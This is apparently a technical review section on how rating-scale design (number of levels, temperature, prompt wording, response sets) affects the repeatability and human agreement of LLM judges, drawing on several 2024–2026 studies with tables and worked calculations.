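Finally, a judge at a temperature of zero may give the same grade every time, which people seldom do. Exact agreement between its runs is then 100% on any scale, but five bands can still make different judges agree more often. If one such judge were always 0.05 stricter than another, the two would give the same grade 80% of the time with five levels, 50% with eleven and never with 101.

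## Tests of repeatability and of agreement between judges

Rounding alone raises exact agreement, so a test of five bands has to show a larger improvement than rounding does. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison of this kind in *PersistBench* to choose the scale for their benchmark.

PersistBench tests chatbots that remember facts about their users. The judge grades how badly a remembered fact distorts a reply where it doesn't belong, or how far the fact leads the chatbot to endorse a user's mistaken belief. In one example, a scientist asks for a memorable speaker biography for a biotech conference. The chatbot has a note that the scientist performs stand-up comedy and worries about colleagues finding out, but its draft mentions the comedy. The judge gave this reply a 5, the worst score.

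### Three judges on six scales

Pulipaka and colleagues had three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast) grade 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten levels. The table shows their results, with a column for the results expected from rounding alone.

| Levels | All three judges identical | Predicted by rounding alone | All three in the same bucket | Majority consensus | Normalized variance |
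|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 40% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 30% | 55.2% | 89.7% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 23% | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 18% | 46.7% | 100.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 14% | 43.3% | 96.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 12% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 0.088 |

The prediction comes from the rounding model, with each judge's noise set at 0.093 so that five levels give 40%. The same noise gives 12% with ten levels, close to the 13.3% that Pulipaka and colleagues found. The other rows are also within about three samples of the prediction, which is normal chance variation for 30 samples. The judges could therefore have been equally noisy with five levels and with ten.

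Correcting for chance doesn't change this. Three judges picking levels at random would all match 4% of the time with five levels and 1% with ten. The usual correction turns 40.0% and 13.3% into 0.38 and 0.12, so the five-level scale keeps most of its advantage, but the correction doesn't remove the matches that rounding creates.

The buckets are more informative, although Pulipaka and colleagues don't define them where they report the test. A bucket must be wider than one band, because the five-level scores fell in the same bucket more often than they matched exactly. The buckets might be low, middle and high, or they might be the benchmark's own categories of pass (1 or 2) and fail (3 to 5).

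All three judges gave identical scores to 12 samples with five levels and 4 with ten. They shared a bucket on 21 samples with five levels and 19 with ten. Grouping scores into buckets shrank the gap between the two scales from eight samples to two, so most of the extra disagreements with ten levels were small. A team that graded from 1 to 10 and grouped the scores afterwards would have lost little agreement. The gap didn't shrink on every scale, since the judges shared a bucket on only 14 samples with eight levels and 13 with nine. Those scales may divide awkwardly into buckets, or the results may be too noisy to rank the scales. It is hard to think of another reason why ten levels should do so much better than nine.

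The last column shows the spread of the three judges' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, and is the best evidence for five levels. Rounding to fewer levels should slightly increase this spread, yet it was lowest with five. However, if Pulipaka and colleagues divided by the top score, the adjustment favours short scales that start at 1, and dividing by the distance between the top and bottom of the scale instead would remove more than half of the difference between five and ten levels.

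Pulipaka and colleagues don't include the longer rubrics in their report of the test, so readers can't tell whether the number of levels or the wording made the difference. The benchmark's five-level rubric describes every band. For example, the middle band for leaked memories is for replies that mix helpful personal details with clearly problematic ones. Longer scales need more descriptions, so either the descriptions changed along with the number of levels or some levels had none. To support using five points, Pulipaka and colleagues also cite Preston and Colman, who recommended more points, and Revilla and colleagues, who limited their result to agree–disagree questions.

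To grade whether a chatbot makes good use of relevant memories, Pulipaka and colleagues chose three levels: failure, partial success and success. In a pilot, they had found finer distinctions hard to validate against human judgments, and they worried that such distinctions would create artificial disagreement.

### Asking the same judge again

Judges can disagree because they have different standards or because each judge's own grades vary from run to run. Repeating a prompt with one judge isolates the second cause. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, ran this test on four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five phrases from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes/no. They asked each judge for five grades of each answer at a temperature of 1 and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha. The main judges were GPT-3.5 and four open models with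 7 billion parameters each, all long obsolete. They graded 1,000 texts for each of four criteria: harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness.

In a smaller test on some of the harmlessness texts, Lee and colleagues varied the temperature and added GPT-4:

| Judge | Temperature | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | Five phrases | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
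| Llama-2 7B | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Llama-2 was more repeatable with ten levels than with five at every temperature. This is the opposite of the PersistBench result, partly because of the choice of statistic. Alpha corrects for chance, and small disagreements on a numeric scale lower it only a little, which gives a finer scale a slight advantage. But if the answers were spread evenly over the scale, rounding ten levels to five would by itself lower an alpha of 0.80 only to about 0.77, and the five-level alpha was 0.68. Llama-2 therefore seems to have handled the ten-level scale better. For GPT-4 the difference is negligible.

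The choice between numbers and phrases mattered more. At a temperature of 1, Llama-2's alpha was 0.68 with five numbers and 0.37 with five phrases. The phrases may have fit the task poorly, because the prompt asked the judge to rate the response on a criterion, such as harmlessness, and contained no statement to agree or disagree with. The phrases and the yes/no scale also made every judge except Mistral less repeatable in the main experiment. Alpha measures distance differently for numbers, ordered phrases and yes/no answers, so comparisons between the columns need some caution.

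None of the four scales had band descriptions, but Lee and colleagues did vary the definition of the criterion. The judge received no definition, a short phrase, or a paragraph of up to about 100 words, and GPT-3.5 wrote the phrases and paragraphs. Repeatability tended to rise with the length of the definition, but without a clear pattern. The paragraphs read like encyclopedia entries. The one for harmlessness mentions pacifism and religious teachings, which gives a judge little help in choosing between a 3 and a 4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for defining criteria at length.

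In a later study, *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings, and found that more capable judges also gave inconsistent judgments. The table gives their alphas on two benchmarks. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, it compares two chatbots' conversations and can declare a tie.

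| Benchmark | Options | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench | 3 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most repeatable of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. On a third benchmark, SummEval, the judges graded news summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were highly repeatable when grading coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas on fluency.

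Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't grade the same texts with different numbers of levels, so their results don't show how many levels are best. But grades could be unsteady even with two options, and on the five-level scale, steadiness varied widely by criterion. Alpha can be low even for a fairly steady judge if nearly all the summaries are fluent, which may partly explain the low alphas for fluency.

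Some newer judges waver far less, as Gemma-4-31B did in Kim and colleagues' scale-reversal study.

### The price of turning randomness off

The easiest way to make a judge repeatable is to lower its temperature. In Lee and colleagues' test, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raised Llama-2's alpha on the five-point scale from 0.68 to 0.95, far more than any choice of numeric scale did. But this doesn't make the grades more accurate. A borderline answer that would have received 0.50 and 0.75 equally often now gets the same grade every time, and that grade may be the wrong one.

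Haldar and Hockenmaier used SummaC, which has human labels, to measure the effect on accuracy. Their metric was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | One run, on average | No randomness | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

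They conclude that turning randomness off hurts performance. But compared with a single ordinary run, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, about as much as it varied between runs. The larger drawback is that a team can no longer combine several different grades by majority vote, which was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than the judge without randomness.

Combining grades can also increase the correlation between different judges. When Lee and colleagues averaged five grades from each judge, Llama-2's correlation with GPT-4 on harmlessness rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Mistral's grades were already consistent, and its correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. The judges may still have differed in strictness, which correlation does not measure.

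### Grading the same answers on two scales

A judge with a stable opinion of an answer should express roughly the same opinion on any sensible scale. Lee and colleagues tested this by taking one grade from each of two scales and calculating alpha between them. On the harmlessness texts, GPT-4's alpha was 0.94 between the 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 scales, 0.91 between the five numbers and the five phrases, and 0.79 between yes/no and the ten-point scale split in two. The 0.94 is almost as high as GPT-4's agreement with itself on either scale, so switching between five and ten levels had little effect on its grades.

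Llama-2 was much less stable. At a temperature of 1, its ratings on five and ten levels agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.68, but its ratings with five numbers and with five phrases agreed hardly at all, with an alpha of 0.05. A modern judge would probably do better with the phrases, as GPT-4 already did. But comparing a five-band prompt with a scale of 0 to 100 changes the labels as well as the number of levels, and the labels may have the larger effect.

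### Small changes to the prompt

A judge that gives identical grades to identical prompts might still change them when the prompt changes slightly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate". The temperature was zero, so the experiment measured stability across prompt versions rather than repeatability in the usual sense.

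Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats a student's answers as imperfect evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly, and it allows for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. Choi and colleagues put the quality of an answer in the place of the student's ability and the four versions of the prompt in the place of the test questions. In their model, the judge forms an impression of an answer's quality, with some random error, and reports the level into which the impression falls. The probability of reaching a given level is

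chance of a score of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

Here a is the sharpness of the prompt version, meaning how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.5, and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0 and 1. With a sharpness of 2, the answer has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5, so it gets exactly 4 in 46% of cases. With a sharpness of 6, it gets exactly 4 in 91% of cases.

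Software works backwards from the grades to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Marginal reliability compares the two:

marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities ÷ (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty)

If the estimates have a variance of 0.8 and their uncertainty, also expressed as a variance, averages 0.2, marginal reliability is 0.80. In that case, 80% of the variation reflects differences between answers and 20% is measurement error. Choi and colleagues treat 0.70 as the minimum.

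Their second measure is prompt sensitivity. For one version of the prompt, they group the answers by score and measure how much estimated quality varies within each group. The average over the groups shows how tightly each score corresponds to one quality. They repeat this for all four versions and calculate

prompt sensitivity = standard deviation of the four averages ÷ their mean

If the four averages are 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22, the result is 0.07, which passes their limit of 0.10. If they are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, it is 0.35.

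This measure can miss instability that shifts every grade equally. If the synonyms made a judge grade every answer one level lower, the same answers would still be grouped together. The averages would therefore be identical and prompt sensitivity would be zero, even though every grade had changed. The measure is also rough because it uses only four versions of the prompt.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the number of levels by having LLM judges grade chatbot replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness on scales of three, five and seven levels. They also tried longer definitions of the criteria and asked the judges to reason before grading. The table averages their results over the three criteria. The reliability column covers all seven judges, and the sensitivity column covers only the five from Google, Alibaba and Meta.

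| Levels | Prompt | Marginal reliability | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Short definitions | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Detailed definitions | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Detailed definitions and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Short definitions | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 7 | Short definitions | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Detailed definitions and reasoning | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Increasing the number of levels from three to five cut the share of measurement error from 20% to 7%, but increasing it to seven brought no further improvement. Results with seven levels were also less uniform. Llama-4-Maverick's reliability for naturalness fell from 0.94 with five levels to 0.81 with seven.

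Chance matches can't explain the gain from three levels to five, because marginal reliability doesn't count matches. But marginal reliability is biased toward scales with more levels, the opposite of exact agreement's bias. A finer grade gives more information about an answer's quality, so reliability should rise with the number of levels if the judge is equally steady on every scale. Part of the gain therefore comes from the measure itself. The lack of any gain from five to seven is more informative, because it suggests that the judges either used the extra levels inconsistently or hardly used them.

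In the three-level prompt as Choi and colleagues print it, the instructions specify scores from 1 to 5, but the output format allows only 1 to 3. If the judges received this version, some of the improvement with five levels could also come from removing the contradiction.

Detailed definitions made the three-level grades less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but hardly affected reliability. With five levels, detailed definitions and reasoning together lowered sensitivity only from 0.21 to 0.20. With three levels, adding reasoning to the detailed definitions raised GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity from about 0.2 to 0.4. The definitions are closer to a rubric than Lee and colleagues' paragraphs because they describe what earns a low score, which for engagingness is a reply that is "dull, generic, minimal, or boilerplate". But they don't describe each level, so this study doesn't test band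 descriptions either.

A judge can have high marginal reliability and still measure the wrong thing. A judge that graded every reply by its length, for example, would be very reliable in this sense. When the judges in Choi and colleagues' study rated computer-generated images from 0 to 10, marginal reliability was at least 0.80 in every case, higher than on most of the text benchmarks, but the correlations with human ratings were close to zero.

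## Tests of agreement with human graders

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which scale brings a judge's grades closest to people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January) found the best agreement on a scale of 0 to 5. In October, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that scales with about a hundred possible scores were more accurate than scales with seven. The January result isn't evidence for coarse bands, because the graders could use fractions on every scale, so 3.7 was a valid score on the shortest one.

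### Twelve people and six models on three ranges

For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 12 graduate students graded 150 items, 25 from each of six public benchmarks. They graded every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with about a week or more between sessions on the same material. Six models graded the same items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The researchers averaged the human scores and the model scores separately for each item, then calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the two averages. The ICC measures how closely the scores themselves agree, relative to how much the items differ.

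| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot conversations) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

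The 0 to 100 range nearly ties with 0 to 5, and the middle range does worst, so shorter ranges are not better in general. The average gap between human and model scores puts the ranges in the same order, but the differences look small on this measure, at 11.1% of the scale for 0 to 5, 12.2% for the middle range and 11.5% for 0 to 100.

Two benchmarks were exceptions, with agreement highest on the 0 to 10 range for MT-Bench and on the 0 to 100 range for STS-B. These results may be due to chance, because each benchmark had only 25 items, and an ICC near 0.5 from 25 items has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The comparison between ranges is somewhat more reliable than that standard error implies, because each range was tested on the same items.

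The researchers allowed fractional scores to separate the effect of the numeric range from that of the number of levels. The MT-Bench prompt permits one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores from 0 to 5. It is the only one of the six prompts that labels parts of the scale, from "Poor" for 0.0–1.0 to "Excellent" for 4.1–5.0. This makes it the closest in the study to a five-band prompt, although it uses one-word labels without describing what an answer must be like to earn them. MT-Bench is also the only benchmark on which the 0 to 10 range did best.

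### Why 0 to 10 did worst

Much of the dip on the 0-to-10 scale seems to come from the people and not from the judges. The researchers also reported results separately for the six men and the six women:

| Agreement (ICC) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Among the women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Between the men and the models | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
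| Between the women and the models | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

On the 0 to 10 scale, the men agreed less both with each other and with the models. The models agreed with each other slightly more on that scale (0.950) than on the other two (0.944 and 0.947). With six people in a group, one or two who used the scale oddly could produce this pattern, so the three scales might well rank differently for agreement with another dozen graders.

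Rerunning the models could also change agreement by as much as changing the range. The researchers repeated the test with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1, a larger difference than any between the pooled results in the first table. The 0-to-5 scale had the highest agreement, or tied for it, in six of the eight comparisons.

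The choice of model affected agreement more than the range did. On 0 to 5, GPT-4o's ICC with people was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596, whereas changing the range moved any one model's ICC by about 0.07 at most. The best range also depended on the model. Gemini and Mistral agreed with people most on 0 to 100, Llama did equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and the other three did best on 0 to 5.

### Low agreement on subjective tasks

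The LLM judges agree with each other almost perfectly across all 150 items, but much less on MT-Bench and SummEval, the two benchmarks where quality is most subjective. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC among the six models was 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, compared with 0.899 and 0.930 among the 12 human graders. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* calls the high overall figure a "reliability illusion" because it comes mostly from benchmarks such as STS-B, where the items differ widely and the right score is fairly clear.

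The comparison slightly favors the human graders. These figures appear to describe the reliability of each group's average, and an average of 12 graders is more reliable than an average of six. The standard formula for adjusting reliability to panel size gives six people about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, still well above the models' figures.

The judges' scores agreed best with human graders' scores on the 0 to 5 scale, but on MT-Bench, SummEval, STS-B and ToxiGen, the judges agreed least with each other on that scale. The differences were mostly small, but they suggest that a scale that improves one kind of agreement may not improve the other.

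The low ICCs between people and models also need careful interpretation, because an ICC can be low even when the average scores are close. On MT-Bench with the 0-to-5 scale, the models' average differed from the people's by only 8.5% of the scale, the smallest gap of any benchmark on that scale, yet the ICC was the lowest. On STS-B the gap was 10.2% and the ICC was 0.905. The ICC can be this low simply because the replies were of similar quality. The MT-Bench result is good enough for checking whether chatbot replies average about 4, but not for picking the best reply.

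The researchers also compared each model with itself across the three ranges, this time on all 5,497 benchmark items. After conversion to a common scale, a model's three scores for a moral decision agreed very well, with an average ICC of 0.958. On MT-Bench the average was 0.740, and Mistral's ICC was 0.479. The researchers ran each range only once, at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement is ordinary run-to-run variation.

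### Ten models on four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human grades fixed and changed only the judge. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and 15 rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, both on a scale from 1 to 7 with every level described. Each sentence's average human rating was the target for the judges. Ten models then graded the sentences with every combination of four scales and three prompt lengths, giving 120 judge designs for sentiment and 120 for toxicity.

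The table shows two kinds of inaccuracy, both in points on the 1-to-7 scale. Error is how far the judge's grade for a sentence is, on average, from the human average for that sentence. Bias is how much too high or too low the judge's grades are on average, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

| Scale | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
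| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Averaged over both qualities, the two finer scales had an error of 0.44 and a bias of 0.08, compared with 0.55 and 0.15 for the two seven-level scales. Part of this difference comes from the misleading zero of the −3 to 3 scale. The other seven-level scale had an error of 0.51 and a bias of 0.10. Compared with that scale alone, the finer scales keep about two-thirds of their advantage in error but little of their advantage in bias.

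Most of what remains probably comes from comparing whole numbers with averages. If ten people give a sentence an average of 4.6, a judge restricted to whole numbers will be off by at least 0.4. Over many sentences, even a perfect judge would be off by an average of 0.25 points using whole numbers from 1 to 7, but by only 0.015 points using 101 levels over the same range.

Real judges also make errors of their own, so the penalty for rounding is smaller than those two figures suggest. A rough estimate is possible with the earlier model of noise and rounding. It takes the judges' measured error on the fine scales as the noise and adds the effect of rounding:

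| | About 100 levels, measured | 1 to 7, predicted | 1 to 7, measured | Five levels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The predictions for seven levels are within 0.01 of what Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured. The judges therefore seem to have assessed the sentences about as well with seven levels as with a hundred, losing accuracy only through rounding. The calculation assumes that average human ratings are spread evenly between whole numbers, which is doubtful for toxicity if many harmless sentences cluster near 1. The last column shows the expected result for five evenly spaced levels over the same range if the band descriptions don't affect the judge's noise, but nobody has tested this.

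A five-band judge can't exactly match an average of human grades that falls between bands. Suppose three people grade an answer 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. Their average is 0.67, and the closest band, 0.75, is still 0.08 away even though most of them chose it. If a team wants to know how often the judge picks the right band, the median or most common human grade is a fairer target. If it wants the judge's scores to track fine differences in the human average, the average is the right target and the rounding error is a real drawback of using bands.

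### Prompt detail and the choice of model

Longer prompts hardly changed the sentiment grades but clearly helped with toxicity. From the shortest prompt to the longest, average error fell from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment and from 0.68 to 0.50 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute much of the toxicity improvement to the longest prompts correcting the misreading of the −3 to 3 scale. The bias results fit this explanation, since prompt length made much less difference to bias once they excluded that scale. The error results fit it less well, since excluding the scale reduced the average effect of prompt length on error only from 0.12 to 0.10 points.

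Some of the gain may come from the extra examples in the longest prompts rather than from the level descriptions. The examples came from sentences on which the human raters largely agreed, so they reflected some of the raters' standard.

In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, given the reference answers. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because for most questions the researchers treated the verdict of at least 90% of the judge designs as correct. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt but only 52% with the longest. The longest prompt tells the judge to fail a response for one critical reasoning error, even if the final answer looks plausible, which would make judges stricter.

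Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because most design choices made little difference. Their toxicity results are a good reason not to apply this advice to vague or contested qualities.

The paper also calls the choice of judge model the dominant source of variation. This is clearest in the direction of the bias. Switching models turned a lenient judge into a strict one, or the reverse, in 83% of comparisons, while changing the scale or the prompt did so in 38 to 53%. But the model mattered least for the error on individual toxicity ratings, with an average effect of 0.07 points, compared with 0.11 for the scale and 0.12 for the prompt.

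No model was reliably the best. Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, five models ranked first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-level scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. A team that picks its judge with one prompt and then changes the scale may therefore end up with a judge that is not the best for the new scale. Averaging the grades of three models reduced the bias by 35 to 37% when their prompts and scales could differ too, and by 19 to 28% when only the models differed.

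### How far the two studies can be reconciled

Both studies included a 0-to-100 scale and a shorter range with decimals, and the two scales performed almost equally well in each study. The ICCs were 0.840 and 0.853 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, and the errors were 0.43 and 0.44 points in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. When a judge can use decimals, the top number on the scale seems to matter little, at least for ordinary ranges that start at zero. The 0-to-10 result is the exception, though the graders may account for much of it.

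The studies conflict only if "0 to 5" means a scale with few levels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's seven-level scales were coarse, and they did worse by about the amount that rounding predicts. The January experiment did not include a coarse scale. Even if its models mostly wrote whole numbers on 0 to 5, the researchers averaged six scores, which gives steps of a sixth of a point, so rounding would have had little effect.

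The comparison is also limited because the two studies changed the scale for different graders. In the January study, people and models changed scale together, so a difference in agreement could come from either group. In the October study, only the judges' scale changed, which makes the scale's effect on them easier to identify, but they were always compared with seven-level human ratings. Neither study shows how much agreement to expect when human graders use the same five bands as the judge. An experiment would settle this if the same people and judges graded one set of answers with five described bands and again on a scale of 0 to 5 with decimals.

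### When more than one band is defensible

Both studies treat the average human score as correct, which is sometimes a poor assumption. One TruthfulQA item in the January study asks who wrote the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". The graded answer says Michael Cunningham wrote it, in *The Hours*. The models gave this answer an average score of 0 out of 5, and the twelve human graders gave it 3.07. The human graders could have produced that average by all choosing scores near 3, or by mostly choosing 0 and 5, in which case hardly any of them chose a score near the average.

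Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined a related problem that exists even with a single grader, which they call rating indeterminacy. A grader following the instructions may find two ratings equally reasonable, either because the item lacks context or because the quality being rated is not fully defined. Most studies still force the grader to pick one rating, which then reflects the grader's habit in doubtful cases as well as the quality of the answer.

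The customer-support email with errors in two of its eight sentences shows how this can affect a test of judges. On the vague grammar scale, "few" errors (0.75) and "some" errors (0.50) both describe the email. Suppose every human grader thinks both ratings fit, and most pick 0.50 when they have to choose one.

| | Bands that seem to fit | Band chosen | Matches the human label? |
|---|---|---|---|
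| People | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.50 | – |
| Judge A | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Judge B | 0.50 only | 0.50 | Yes |

Judge A gets no credit even though it uses the scale exactly as people do, while Judge B uses it differently and gets full marks. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable. For each rating, the method compares the share of people who included it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that included it. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these shares, averaged over all items, so lower is better. On this email, Judge A scores 0 and Judge B scores 1, because Judge B leaves out the 0.75 rating, which every person includes.

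Ordinary grades can't be converted into response sets afterwards. If 60% of graders choose "toxic" and 40% choose "not toxic", they may hold firm, opposite views, or they may all think both answers reasonable and lean slightly towards "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices reveal the underlying sets only if the scale has an option for every possible set, such as a "maybe" that graders must use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Five bands can form 31 sets, or nine if graders only ever hesitate between two neighbouring bands (the five single bands and the four adjacent pairs).

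Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that testing judges against forced choices could lead to a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In a toxicity example from an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first against forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. But on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, both approaches picked the same judge.

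The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the datasets contained only each person's single choice. They assumed that some share of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and tried a range of values for that share. They took the range from the models' response sets, which they collected by asking each model ten times. For the fluency of summaries, the share ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. The experiments show how badly forced choices can mislead if people are as undecided as models, but they don't measure how undecided people are.

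The method also needs some adaptation for five bands. Its scoring rule ignores the order of the bands, so a judge that wrongly includes a neighbouring band is penalised as much as one that includes a band at the other end of the scale. Guerdan and colleagues limit the framework to discrete scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* cites them for the idea that discrete scales may introduce indeterminacy, but they did not compare discrete scales with continuous ones. They define indeterminacy as coming from the instructions and missing context. A scale of 0 to 100 with no descriptions would give a grader a larger number of defensible scores for most answers, though those scores would usually be closer together.

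An easy first step is to give both people and judges a rule for doubtful cases, such as choosing the lower band when two fit. They then resolve the same doubt in the same way, so Judge A would no longer do worse than Judge B on the email. The grades still wouldn't show which cases were doubtful, since 0.50 could mean "only 0.50" or "0.50 or 0.75".

If the doubt matters, graders can mark every band they consider defensible, which gives a response set for each answer. That takes more effort, but not every answer needs it. In the simulations, about 100 items with both a single choice and a response set were enough to correct the rest of the data almost as well as response sets for every item would have. The team using the grades can then decide how to count doubtful cases. A health service might treat "0.50 or 0.75" as 0.50, while a company checking marketing copy might prefer 0.75.

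For old data with nothing but single choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how people's grades and the judge's grades spread over the options. The measure that worked best for them was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human grades to the judge's:

divergence = sum over all bands of: human share × log(human share ÷ judge share)

Suppose that 60% of people choose 0.50 and 40% choose 0.75. A judge that splits its repeated runs equally between the two has a divergence of 0.02, using natural logarithms. A judge that gives 0.50 in 95% of runs and 0.75 in the rest has a divergence of 0.56, although its most common grade matches the majority label. The measure needs several grades per answer from both the people and the judge. It is infinite if the judge never uses a band that some people chose, so it is of little use for a judge that always gives an answer the same grade, unless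 the team first adds a small probability to every band. In the simulations, the measure worked nearly as well as response sets as long as fewer than about 20 to 30% of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

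## Bunched grades, ties and finer scores from coarse bands

A judge may use far fewer grades than its scale offers. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 grades of news summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, and the judges hardly used 1 to 60. Grades of 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby grades such as 92.

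In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps but used only a few of the available grades. In one set of 15, every grade was either 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150, the only other grades were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. The judge's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so a reader who checked only those would not have noticed the bunching.

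### How bunching causes ties

If two answers fall in the same band, their grades can't show which is better. The chance that two randomly chosen answers both fall in a given band is the square of that band's share. If 80% of answers get the top band, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of random pairs tie there. If the other four bands get 5% each, ties in those bands add another 1%. In general:

share of tied pairs = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band)²

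effective levels = 1 ÷ share of tied pairs

A judge that uses all five bands equally ties on 20% of pairs and has five effective levels. The bunched judge ties on 65% of pairs and has about 1.5 effective levels. The bunched case is realistic, since GPT-5 mini gave the top score 78.9% of the time on an ordinary five-point scale in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*.

Tied grades can be correct. If a chatbot answers easy questions and the source supports every claim in 80% of its answers, a fact-checking judge should put those 80% in the top band. The team then needs harder questions or another criterion to separate the answers. Comparing the judge's grades with human grades of the same answers shows whether the ties are correct or the judge is missing differences.

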